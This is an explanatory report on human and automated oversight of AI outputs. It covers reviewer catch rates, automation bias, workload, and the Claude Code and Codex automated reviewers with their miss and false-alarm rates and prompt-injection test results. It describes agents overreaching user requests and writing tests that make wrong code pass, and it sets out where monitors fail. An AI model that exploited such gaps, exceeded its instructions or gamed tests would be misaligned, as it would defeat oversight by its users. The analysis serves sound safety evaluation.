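In the clinic, software turns a recording of the visit into a draft note, and the clinician signs it. Unlike most reviewers, she was present for what the draft describes. Her memory fades, so she checks a draft better the same afternoon than on Friday with thirty others.

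Missing information is especially hard to notice. A note that omits the patient's penicillin allergy can read well, so the clinician has to check it against the transcript or her memory. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026), a review of 78 studies, lists the omission of critical information among the risks. Only 56% of the studies specified any human oversight, and 11% described monitoring after deployment. These figures reflect what researchers reported, and most of the studies used past cases or simulations, so practice in clinics may differ.

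A note that only records what happened during the visit isn't a recommendation. If the software adds a suggested diagnosis, the clinician has to judge the suggestion separately, and the developer has to consider the FDA's test. California's AB 1979 is more direct. According to PYMNTS, it bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment.

A code reviewer can see exactly which lines changed and run the code before release. Tests are weaker evidence if the agent that wrote the code also wrote them. If an agent mistakenly sets the refund period to sixty days instead of thirty, it may also write a test that expects sixty, and the code will pass. The reviewer should therefore check the tests against the original requirement. This takes time, and Kang cites research in which AI-assisted coding came with 91% longer review times. A prompt change can go through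 a similar review, but the reviewer learns less about what the system will do from reading the altered sentence.

The approval must also apply to the exact version that goes live. If the agent adds a small fix after the developer approves, the fix needs its own review. Code-hosting services such as GitHub can cancel an earlier approval automatically when this happens.

For the refund assistant's draft reply, the most important evidence is the policy passage the draft relies on, shown with its date so that the clerk can notice if the assistant retrieved last year's deadline. If the customer writes again before the reply goes out, perhaps to add that two plates were broken as well as the bowl, the approved reply is out of date even though its text hasn't changed. The shop could eventually check only a sample of replies that give delivery dates, while a clerk continues to read every reply that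 promises money.

### Who is responsible for a missed error

Critics rightly object that a duty of human review can shift blame to the reviewer without giving her the means to review. If 300 drafts reach a clerk in a seven-hour day, she has 84 seconds for each, with no breaks. If a proper check takes three minutes, she can do only 140. Her employer can still name her as the reviewer of all 300 and blame her for an error in a draft she had no time to check.

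Better technology may not solve this. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that accurate systems are harder to supervise because people trust them more and notice fewer of their failures. The current text of Article 14 names automation bias, contrary to the post's claim that the article doesn't acknowledge such problems. However, it doesn't specify how an organisation should counter that bias.

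Article 14 imposes its design duties on the provider, and Article 26 requires the deployer to choose suitable overseers and support them. Neither gives the individual reviewer a legal duty of her own. California likewise puts the burden of proof and the penalty on the employer. But these laws don't protect a reviewer from dismissal, and a clinician who signs a note also has professional obligations. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* adds that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the person overseeing it followed the provider's instructions.

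Under the FDA's test, a developer can avoid device regulation partly because a clinician is able to check the software's recommendations. If a bad recommendation then harms a patient, the developer can argue that the clinician should have caught it. This argument is fair if the clinician had the evidence and the time to read it, but much weaker if the hospital allowed only ten seconds for the review.

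Defenders of mandatory review can reply that organisations should fix the conditions instead of removing the reviewer. Article 26's requirement of authority and support gives this a legal basis, if regulators ask for proof. IAPP's article on evidence gaps reports that firms often assume an organisational chart is enough. A chart identifies the reviewer but doesn't show whether she could do the job. Better evidence would include her training, the number of items she receives each day, the time a proper check takes and examples of outputs she refused without penalty.

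The reply is convincing only if the organisation bears the consequences of an impossible workload. The review log can help show that the workload was impossible, but it can also be used unfairly against the clerk. A five-second approval looks careless unless it is compared with the length of her queue. It is reasonable to hold her responsible for not looking if she had three minutes, the right evidence and the authority to refuse. But if the shop gave her 84 seconds for a three-minute check, most of the responsibility should fall on the manager who set the workload.

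## How often human reviewers catch errors

A clerk with three minutes for each claim, the right evidence and the authority to refuse will still approve some wrong refunds. Measuring her catch rate requires knowing in advance which claims are wrong, because approval records show only which ones she approved.

### A dangerous command among routine requests

In 2026 Anthropic ran an experiment on how people answer approval requests for coding commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a dedicated test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

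Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

With this many testers, chance would vary the overall figure only from about 12% to 16%. The bigger concerns are that Anthropic published the result in the same article as its figures on broad permission rules, so it had the same reason to stress how badly manual approval worked, and that "clearly dangerous" is the company's own description of the commands.

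The test environment could have biased the result in either direction. The testers weren't working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted, so a developer with a year's work on the same computer might read more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue or habit, but it may partly reflect which testers were still answering requests. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because five out of six testers missed the command early in the session.

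In the review-cost formula, with 2% of refunds wrong and a £1 review as before, a catch rate of 13.6% raises the refund threshold from about £83 to

$$\frac{1}{0.02 \times 0.136} \approx 368$$

or about £368. At 17% it would be £294, and at 5% it would be £1,000. These figures are only an illustration, since recognising a dangerous command is a different task from judging a photo of a chipped dish.

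On a £400 refund, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors saves only about £1.09 of the £8 expected loss. The shop would need most of its protection to come from elsewhere, such as a lower limit on what the assistant can pay, so a higher threshold still doesn't justify letting the assistant pay £350 refunds alone.

### What a 97% acceptance rate can mean

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of the single actions it asks permission to take, according to Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93%. The two figures may cover different users and kinds of request, so they are weak evidence of a trend. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve requests reflexively, though it grants that most of the commands are probably safe.

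We can't tell from the acceptance rate alone whether reviewers are careful. Suppose 2% of requests are wrong. A careful reviewer who stops all of these, and mistakenly refuses 1% of the good ones, accepts 97% overall. A reviewer who refuses 3% of requests at random also accepts 97%, but stops only 3% of the wrong ones. The experiment is much better evidence of carelessness, because the vendor knew which request was wrong.

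The same users reject plans far more often, turning down 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work. If they were simply too lazy to read, they would presumably approve the plans as well.

One likely reason is that people know more about what they want than about how to get it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to list the decisions in each one and attribute them to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. A developer who asks for a new login page can tell whether the plan describes the page she wants, but she may not understand a long command full of options that the agent has chosen.

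However, the 39% figure doesn't measure how often users catch errors, because a user may reject a sound plan if she prefers another approach or if reading it gave her a better idea. Changing direction is also easier before the work starts, because refusing a command mid-task holds up the work. A plan may omit a dangerous step that the agent adds only later, when something fails.

The comparison suggests that the shop should ask clerks about things they can judge. Suppose a delivery van floods and 200 customers claim for ruined parcels. A clerk can probably give a good answer to "Should we refund everyone whose parcel was in the van?" She is less likely to judge 200 separate requests well when each shows only an order number and an amount. Someone would still need to check the list of refunds against the van's records, in case it includes parcels that weren't in the van.

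### Watching instead of approving

Some users stop approving individual actions and watch the agent instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

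Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and the second approach may be a better use of time for a developer who can undo a bad edit.

The numbers could also reflect weaker oversight. As The Decoder points out, even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. Anthropic used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction; in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much; and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. The users with 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users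 even as beginners. The interruption rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions new or experienced users stopped.

Independent data also suggest that users object fairly often, but late. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' coding sessions, people interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the work they left to it. They pushed back on its response after about 46% of their instructions. Most objections therefore came after the agent had finished a turn. An objection at that point can still get a badly written function fixed, but it can't stop a payment the agent has already made.

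The two studies differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In *SWE-chat*, the agent asked in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, less often than people interrupted it. The samples and definitions differ, but a shop shouldn't assume its assistant will ask a clerk whenever it should.

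*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combined interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitored an agent varied with how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how tired or short of time they were. Matching monitoring to perceived risk is sensible as long as the perception is right, but a £20 refund feels harmless even when it is the fortieth payment to the same fraudster.

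### Advice that looks right

A reviewer with automation bias can read every word of a proposal and still miss the error because she trusts the system that wrote it, so she needs a reason to doubt it. Someone who approves a command without reading it has a slightly different problem, because she needs a reason to read it at all.

A randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan comes closer to testing automation bias directly. The trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 participants had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each received six invented cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Half the physicians were offered error-free suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors,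 in three of the six cases according to the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx. Under the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, blinded reviewers scored the answers.

About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT. AI-Rx reports that those offered flawed advice had a mean score of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. The difference is 11.6 percentage points, but the newsletter also gives a reduction of 14 points, presumably adjusted for differences between the groups. The share of correct first-choice diagnoses was 18.3 points lower among physicians offered flawed advice.

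The trial doesn't give a catch rate that can be compared with 13.6%. Its comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice, so a physician who ignored every flawed suggestion would still have lacked the help the other group got. Some of the gap therefore reflects missing help rather than harm from the errors. But the flawed group also received correct advice on three of its six cases. If the errors did harm only in the other three, the gap there would be about twice the average, or 23 points.

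The group was small and the patients were invented, but random assignment makes this study better evidence about cause than any comparison of usage figures. The physicians had training, were free to ignore the advice, and had only six cases each rather than a long queue, which rules out some easy explanations. An afternoon's course on the limits of AI will probably help a shop's clerks less than the shop hopes.

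### Twice the work for each reviewer

Most organisations introduce generative AI to produce more, and somebody has to review the extra output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

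By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that a person approved without comment stayed at about 50%.

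Because the number of pull requests tripled, these percentages understate the change. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total grew by a factor of 3.1, so the number of these pull requests grew about ninefold. The number with a written comment grew by a factor of about 1.7, not much more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. It seems that each reviewer could do only a fairly fixed amount of careful review, and that the extra work was handled through quick approvals and automated checks.

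A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read the code closely and found nothing to say. The company's records also show no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that reversed earlier work declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects nobody has found yet, and that the changes labelled as AI-written may tend to be safer ones.

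The flat reversal rate could mean that the lost reviews had seldom caught anything serious, or the errors may be there and appear later. The study can't show which is right, and it covers one company with an unusually generous budget for AI tools, where developers chose when to start using them. It is good evidence that review gets thinner when output grows faster than the number of reviewers, but not of how many errors get through as a result.

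AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to the merge, even after controlling for size, author and month. If the shop's assistant tripled the number of draft replies and the shop hired 50% more clerks, it should expect longer queues and less careful reading.

### Remedies, and which ones anyone has measured

Some direct evidence supports changing what the reviewer sees. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of an approval request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file it built earlier from the raw invoices. Nothing in the request itself is suspicious, because the file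 looks ordinary and the auditor is an approved recipient.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
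| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The advantage of the consequence summary over the log is less certain. After adjustment, the interval ran from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to about 4 points more, and Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory. The summary also did not help when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps.

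Even the short description worked much better here than the requests in Anthropic's experiment. This may be partly because half of the requests here were unsafe, which soon gave the volunteers reason to suspect all of them. A clerk who sees one wrong refund in fifty has less reason to be suspicious and will probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

Better screens also take longer to review. Suppose the consequence summary raises the cost of a refund review from £1 to £2 and the catch rate from 45% to 76%. If 2% of refunds are wrong, the extra £1 saves more than it costs only on refunds above about £160. The shop could reasonably use a short request for smaller refunds and the fuller one for the rest.

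Having the reviewer decide before she sees the machine's answer is meant to reduce automation bias. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (Bani, 2026), a review of AI in cancer pathology, lists an independent first read among the designs that researchers have tested with pathologists. It also recommends recording each case where the pathologist overrides the software. In the shop, an independent first read would make it hard for the clerk to approve a refund without looking, but it would take away much of the time the assistant was meant to save. Reading slides is also rather different from reading claims, so the shop would need to measure the benefit for itself.

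Planting known errors among approval requests shows how often reviewers catch them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls this habituation testing and proposes it as evidence that human approval works. The system blocks the planted requests even if the reviewer approves them.

Planting errors mainly measures how often reviewers catch them. It may also keep reviewers alert, but the proposal doesn't include an experiment to test this. If the shop's clerks catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. The £83 threshold could then lie anywhere between about £69 and £109, which is precise enough, so 50 planted errors are enough to choose a refund limit. The planted errors should be rare and resemble real ones, or the clerks will learn to recognise them without getting better at catching real mistakes.

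The one controlled test cited here went against the remedy of sending reviewers fewer approval requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action separately. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data.

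The rules cut the number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9 per person. But the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the group asked to approve every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. Counting the time spent writing them, the rules didn't reliably save time either.

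Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the number of requests may not have caused the difference. Eighteen requests is also a light load, and cutting it to eleven wouldn't reduce fatigue much. Still, the result suggests that people who get fewer requests don't automatically review the remaining ones more carefully.

Removing requests from review can help even if the catch rate stays the same, provided the shop removes the right ones. Suppose 1,000 refund requests include 20 wrong ones, and a reliable rule can settle 700 of the correct ones without a clerk. The remaining 300 still contain all 20 errors, so their error rate is 6.7% instead of 2%. At a catch rate of 13.6%, a £1 review then breaks even when the average error would lose the shop £110, down from £368. In Anthropic's analysis of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, Claude classed only 0.8%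 of the actions as irreversible. If that is even roughly right, organisations could drop many approval requests before they reached the ones that matter most.

There is less evidence for combining requests into larger decisions. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with them, but nobody planted errors in those plans to test whether reviewers would catch them. Larger decisions also make each mistake bigger. A clerk who might have made a few small errors reviewing 200 refunds one at a time could make one large error by carelessly approving them as a batch.

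The case for limiting reviewers' workloads rests on the fall from 17% to 5% during Anthropic's sessions and on the thinner reviews that He and colleagues observed. Neither study assigned some reviewers a lighter load and compared the results. A limit is still a sensible precaution when reviewers don't have enough time to do a proper review, as with the clerk who had 84 seconds for a three-minute check.

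The shop could find a suitable limit by planting errors at random points in the shift. If clerks catch 60% of them in the first hour and only 30% in the fourth, about 42 errors in each of those hours would usually be enough to detect the difference. The shop could then send the largest refunds to clerks at the start of their shifts and move clerks to other work after the third hour.

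## Automated reviewers in place of human approval

Even if the shop has rested clerks review the largest refunds, its staff won't have time to check every claim properly. The shop could pass some of the rest to an automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks proposed actions in place of a person. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both built one into their coding agents.

OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex in April. Claude Code's equivalent, auto mode, began as a preview in March and became available to all users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Hall reported in *PSA* (2026) that auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. In an October update, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would adopt the same default on those plans the following week.

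As of version 2.1.283, Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), based on a check of the software in November, lists three exceptions that still start in Manual mode: non-interactive runs, programs built with Anthropic's developer kit, and organisations using the configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

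OpenAI has been more cautious about the default. In September, its *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions page, still recommended starting with "Ask for approval", and desktop app users had to turn on Auto-review themselves. A company that wants people to approve Claude Code's commands now has to choose Manual mode, which an administrator can set for everyone through managed settings.

### From a proposed action to a refusal

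Suppose a developer tells Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project). The agent first lists the branches, which needs no review because it only reads information. Most edits to project files also need no review, because the developer can undo them. The agent then proposes to delete branches from the shared server. If a permission rule covers the command, the rule usually determines whether it runs. Otherwise the command goes to the automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

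The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's commentary or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, explains that the commentary could contain persuasive excuses for a bad action and that hostile text usually enters through the results. A separate check scans the results before they reach the agent. Without the results, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from, such as the number of a job that the agent is trying to cancel.

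The March design runs a quick yes-or-no check first, then a slower one with written reasoning only if the quick check flags the action. The classifier should block the branch deletion because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the developer may have meant only the copies on her own computer.

The agent then receives the reason for the refusal and can try a safer approach, such as deleting only the local copies. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the developer receives approval requests again. Auto mode resumes when she approves the action.

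A non-interactive run may have nobody to ask for approval. In March, Anthropic ended such runs once they reached the limit on refusals. According to the current documentation, Claude Code still blocks the action but lets the agent continue with its other work. This is convenient for overnight jobs, but repeated refusals no longer stop the agent.

Codex relies more on its sandbox. When the agent needs to go beyond it, for example to download a file, Codex sends the approval request to a reviewer agent instead of the user. The reviewer receives a shortened transcript with the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, and returns a decision with a reason.

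After a refusal, Codex tells the agent not to try to get the same result another way. The agent must find a "materially safer" alternative or stop and ask the user. Codex ends the turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may refuse it again.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent keeps the same writable folders and network limits, and the automated reviewer settles only requests that a person would otherwise have had to answer. The agent still becomes more autonomous, moving from L4 towards L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because people approve fewer of its actions.

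The shop could make a similar swap by having an automated reviewer decide on refunds between £50 and £100. The program that carries out the reviewer's decisions should then have its own key with a £100 limit, so that the assistant's key can stay at £50.

### Ten thousand actions at OpenAI

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of replacing human approval with Auto-review using the 10,000 Codex actions mentioned earlier, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the number of requests sent to a person fell from 720 to 3.

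The example shows how many interruptions the reviewer saves, but not how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous. If all seven refusals were correct and the reviewer stops about 90% of dangerous requests, it probably missed about one. But some of the seven refused actions may have been harmless, and nobody has published a check of the approved actions.

The reviewer also never examined the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that harm is still possible there, since software the agent changes may later run outside it. The numbers depend on the sandbox settings. A team could reduce the 720 by allowing more actions inside the sandbox, but more actions would then go unreviewed.

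### Missed dangers and false alarms

The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer allows, or one minus the catch rate. The false alarm rate is the share of safe actions that it blocks.

| Test | Cases | Missed dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: real actions by Claude Code for its staff | 10,000 | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, March: real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | 17% | – |
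| Anthropic, March: invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic, August: dangerous commands from the tester experiment | 1,053 | 11% | – |
| OpenAI, April: real requests to leave the sandbox | Unpublished | – | About 0.9% |
| OpenAI, April: invented actions that went too far | Unpublished | 9.7% | – |

In OpenAI's internal use, Auto-review refused 0.9% of requests. This figure is only an estimate of the false alarm rate, because some of those refusals may have been correct.

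Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it is probably the most informative figure in the table because it comes from cases where an agent in real use tried to do something it shouldn't. With only 52 cases, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. It leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier might miss more often.

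In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Anthropic accepted more missed dangerous actions in exchange for fewer false alarms. The quick first check alone missed 6.6% of the real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second check cut the false alarms by about 95%, to 0.4%, but more than doubled the misses, to 17%.

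On these figures, the second check kept the block on about 89% of the dangerous actions that the first had flagged. An organisation with more at stake might prefer to send everything the first check flags to a person, but that would improve on the second check only if the reviewer stopped a larger share of the dangerous actions. The testers in Anthropic's experiment fell far short of that rate.

Even a reviewer with a low false alarm rate can be wrong in most of its refusals, because safe actions far outnumber dangerous ones. If 10 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous, a reviewer with Anthropic's March rates would block about 8 of them, along with 40 safe ones, so five out of six refusals would be mistakes. This is tolerable when the agent can find another route by itself. If every refusal went to a person, they would soon learn that most of the blocked actions were harmless, and might begin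 approving them out of habit.

It also means that a count of refusals is weak evidence of safety. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto had at least one refusal in about 10% of sessions, and cites this as evidence that the classifier works. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 safe actions has a 10% chance of at least one refusal, so false alarms could account for most of Gusto's figure.

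### The same commands, judged by people and by the classifier

The clearest advantage of an automated reviewer is that fatigue doesn't affect it. In the tester experiment, the classifier's catch rate stayed at 89% as sessions got longer, while the testers' rate fell.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. It missed 116, and the testers blocked only 6 of those, or about 5%. If every command had needed approval from both, the catch rate would have been 89.6%, hardly better than the classifier alone. A second check by someone who clicks through requests therefore adds very little, though a careful specialist might do much better.

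The 89% doesn't show that auto mode had improved since March, when it missed 17% of real cases, because a clearly dangerous command should be easier to recognise than one that subtly exceeds the user's instructions. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands the vendor used. If the same few appeared repeatedly, the result is less precise than readers would expect from the number of testers.

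### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

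Of the flagged sessions under manual approval, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under auto mode. Anthropic found that auto mode had the lower share at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk in an ordinary session. Suppose Claude Code ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automatic ones. The rates would imply 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful automatic ones, so auto mode would have had slightly more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. If the systems had flagged fewer automatic sessions than manual ones, auto mode's advantage would be larger than it looks. Anthropic didn't publish the numbers needed to work this out.

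The users weren't assigned to a mode at random either. Auto mode was still a preview in May and June, and the people who chose it may have had safer projects or better backups. The result is encouraging because it concerns actual harm rather than planted commands, but a randomized experiment would be much stronger evidence.

### Why the companies' figures can't be compared

OpenAI reports that its Codex reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions, and Anthropic's March test implies a catch rate of 83%, but these figures do not establish that Codex has the better reviewer, because OpenAI used invented cases and Anthropic used real ones. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of invented attempts to send data outside and 17% of real overreaching actions. These two Anthropic tests covered different dangers, but they show how much a miss rate can depend on the choice of cases.

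The reviewers also judge different actions. Auto-review judges only requests to leave the sandbox or take some other action that needs approval. Claude Code's classifier works with or without a sandbox and may have to judge commands that Codex would run inside its sandbox without review. If there is no sandbox, a command that the classifier wrongly allows may therefore be able to reach anything on the developer's account.

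The false alarm rates have similar problems. Auto-review refused about 0.9% of the requests it received, or 0.07% of all the agent's actions. It appears to interrupt people more than Anthropic's product if the first figure is compared with Anthropic's 0.4%, and less if the second is. Both companies have also changed their reviewers since the spring.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products in 72 scenarios, run ten times each, in which outside content contained hostile instructions. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But with permission checks turned off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. Nearly all of the Claude models' resistance therefore came from the models rather than auto mode, so the test is weak evidence of how much auto mode adds.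 For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 19.03% with full access, which suggests that the sandbox and reviewer together helped. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with attacks designed to find its weaknesses. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Anthropic never had access to some of the attacks, so the improvement probably wasn't limited to the examples it had studied. The 7% figure is for deliberate attacks, so it doesn't estimate the miss rate in ordinary work.

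### When to make the swap

The case for automated review is strongest when people would otherwise approve almost everything or turn the checks off. In *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, thezvi judges auto mode not entirely safe but much safer than skipping permissions. An automated reviewer can cheaply examine every request, and it removes one of the main reasons for writing broad permission rules.

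Suppose an automated review costs the shop 1p and 2% of refunds are wrong. At the error rates Anthropic reported in March, the review would pay for itself on refunds above about 60p, before counting false alarms. If every false alarm cost the shop £20 in complaints and lost custom, as in the earlier example, the threshold would rise to just over £5. The shop could avoid most of that cost by sending refused claims to a clerk instead of rejecting them outright.

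The programmer Simon Willison objected in March that AI-based protection is inherently unpredictable. He wants coding agents to run by default in a deterministic sandbox, which applies the same limits on files and network connections every time. Anthropic agrees that any probabilistic defence will miss something, and says it has put most of its engineering effort into containment. Willison's objection is a good reason to keep the sandbox, but it doesn't settle who should answer an agent's requests to leave it, because a person's answers are also unpredictable.

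Harm can also rise despite a lower miss rate if the agent does more. If the agent takes twice as many risky actions and the reviewer misses 10% of them instead of 15%, the number missed rises by a third. Anthropic says users at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Those users may have been more productive to begin with, but the companies want the reviewer partly so that agents can work for longer. The extra code also leaves human reviewers with more to check later, as He and colleagues found.

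Both companies warn against relying too heavily on these systems. In March Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves each action, and that it was no substitute for careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure. In August it still recommended that users review such changes themselves. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security or defend against a model that deliberately hides its aims, and that in testing it approved some commands it should have refused.

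Anthropic's warning is hard to reconcile with its choice of default, because a developer who changes nothing will start in auto mode whether she is editing a test page or the live payment system, and has to remember the advice herself. Her employer can address this with rules that always require a person to approve particular commands, since auto mode still follows such rules. The shop could similarly have a fixed rule that sends refunds above £100 to a clerk. An automated reviewer can't replace a person where the law requires one to review a decision, as California's does for some dismissals.

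The shop also can't copy Anthropic's design unchanged. In that design the reviewer doesn't see tool results, which works for many coding commands because the user's request and the command itself often contain enough to judge the command. To judge a refund, the reviewer needs the customer's message, her photo and the order. The assistant has read the same untrusted material, so the reviewer may repeat its mistake. The permission rules and the limits on the payment keys therefore have to work even when both models are wrong.

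None of the published error rates applies to claims for chipped dishes. Before replacing any clerks, the shop could give the automated reviewer and the clerks the same past claims, including some it knows are wrong, and compare what each catches. It should also count the errors both miss, because those would get through even if the shop used the two together.

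## Version control for prompts

If the shop compares its clerks with an automated reviewer, the results apply only to the reviewer it tested. If a developer later rewrites the reviewer's prompt, its catch rate may change, and unless the shop kept a record, nobody can tell which prompt produced the old figure. Version control means storing every version of a file, along with who changed it, when and why, so that people can compare versions and restore an earlier one. Programmers do this for code, usually with a program called Git. A Git repository holds a project's files and their history. Each saved change is called a commit and includes a short message from its author explaining it.

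### Why the prompt's text is not enough

Suppose the shop stores every version of the refund assistant's system prompt and nothing else. In April the assistant starts accepting claims made after forty days, although the policy allows thirty and nobody has edited the prompt since January. The vendor may have updated the model, a developer may have switched off a filter or raised the temperature setting, which makes the output vary more, or someone may have added a draft returns policy to the documents the assistant searches. The shop can't tell from the prompt's history which of these happened. tianpan.co's *Prompt Versioning Done Right* (2026), a post on an engineering blog, warns that teams that version only the text routinely misdiagnose such faults.

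Developers write a sentence or two to explain what each tool does. These descriptions are easy to overlook, but the model reads them along with the prompt. tianpan.co's *The AI Changelog Problem* (2026) therefore counts a rewritten tool description as a prompt change. If the description of the refund tool changes from "refund a damaged item" to "refund an item", the assistant may start refunding undamaged items, such as unwanted gifts.

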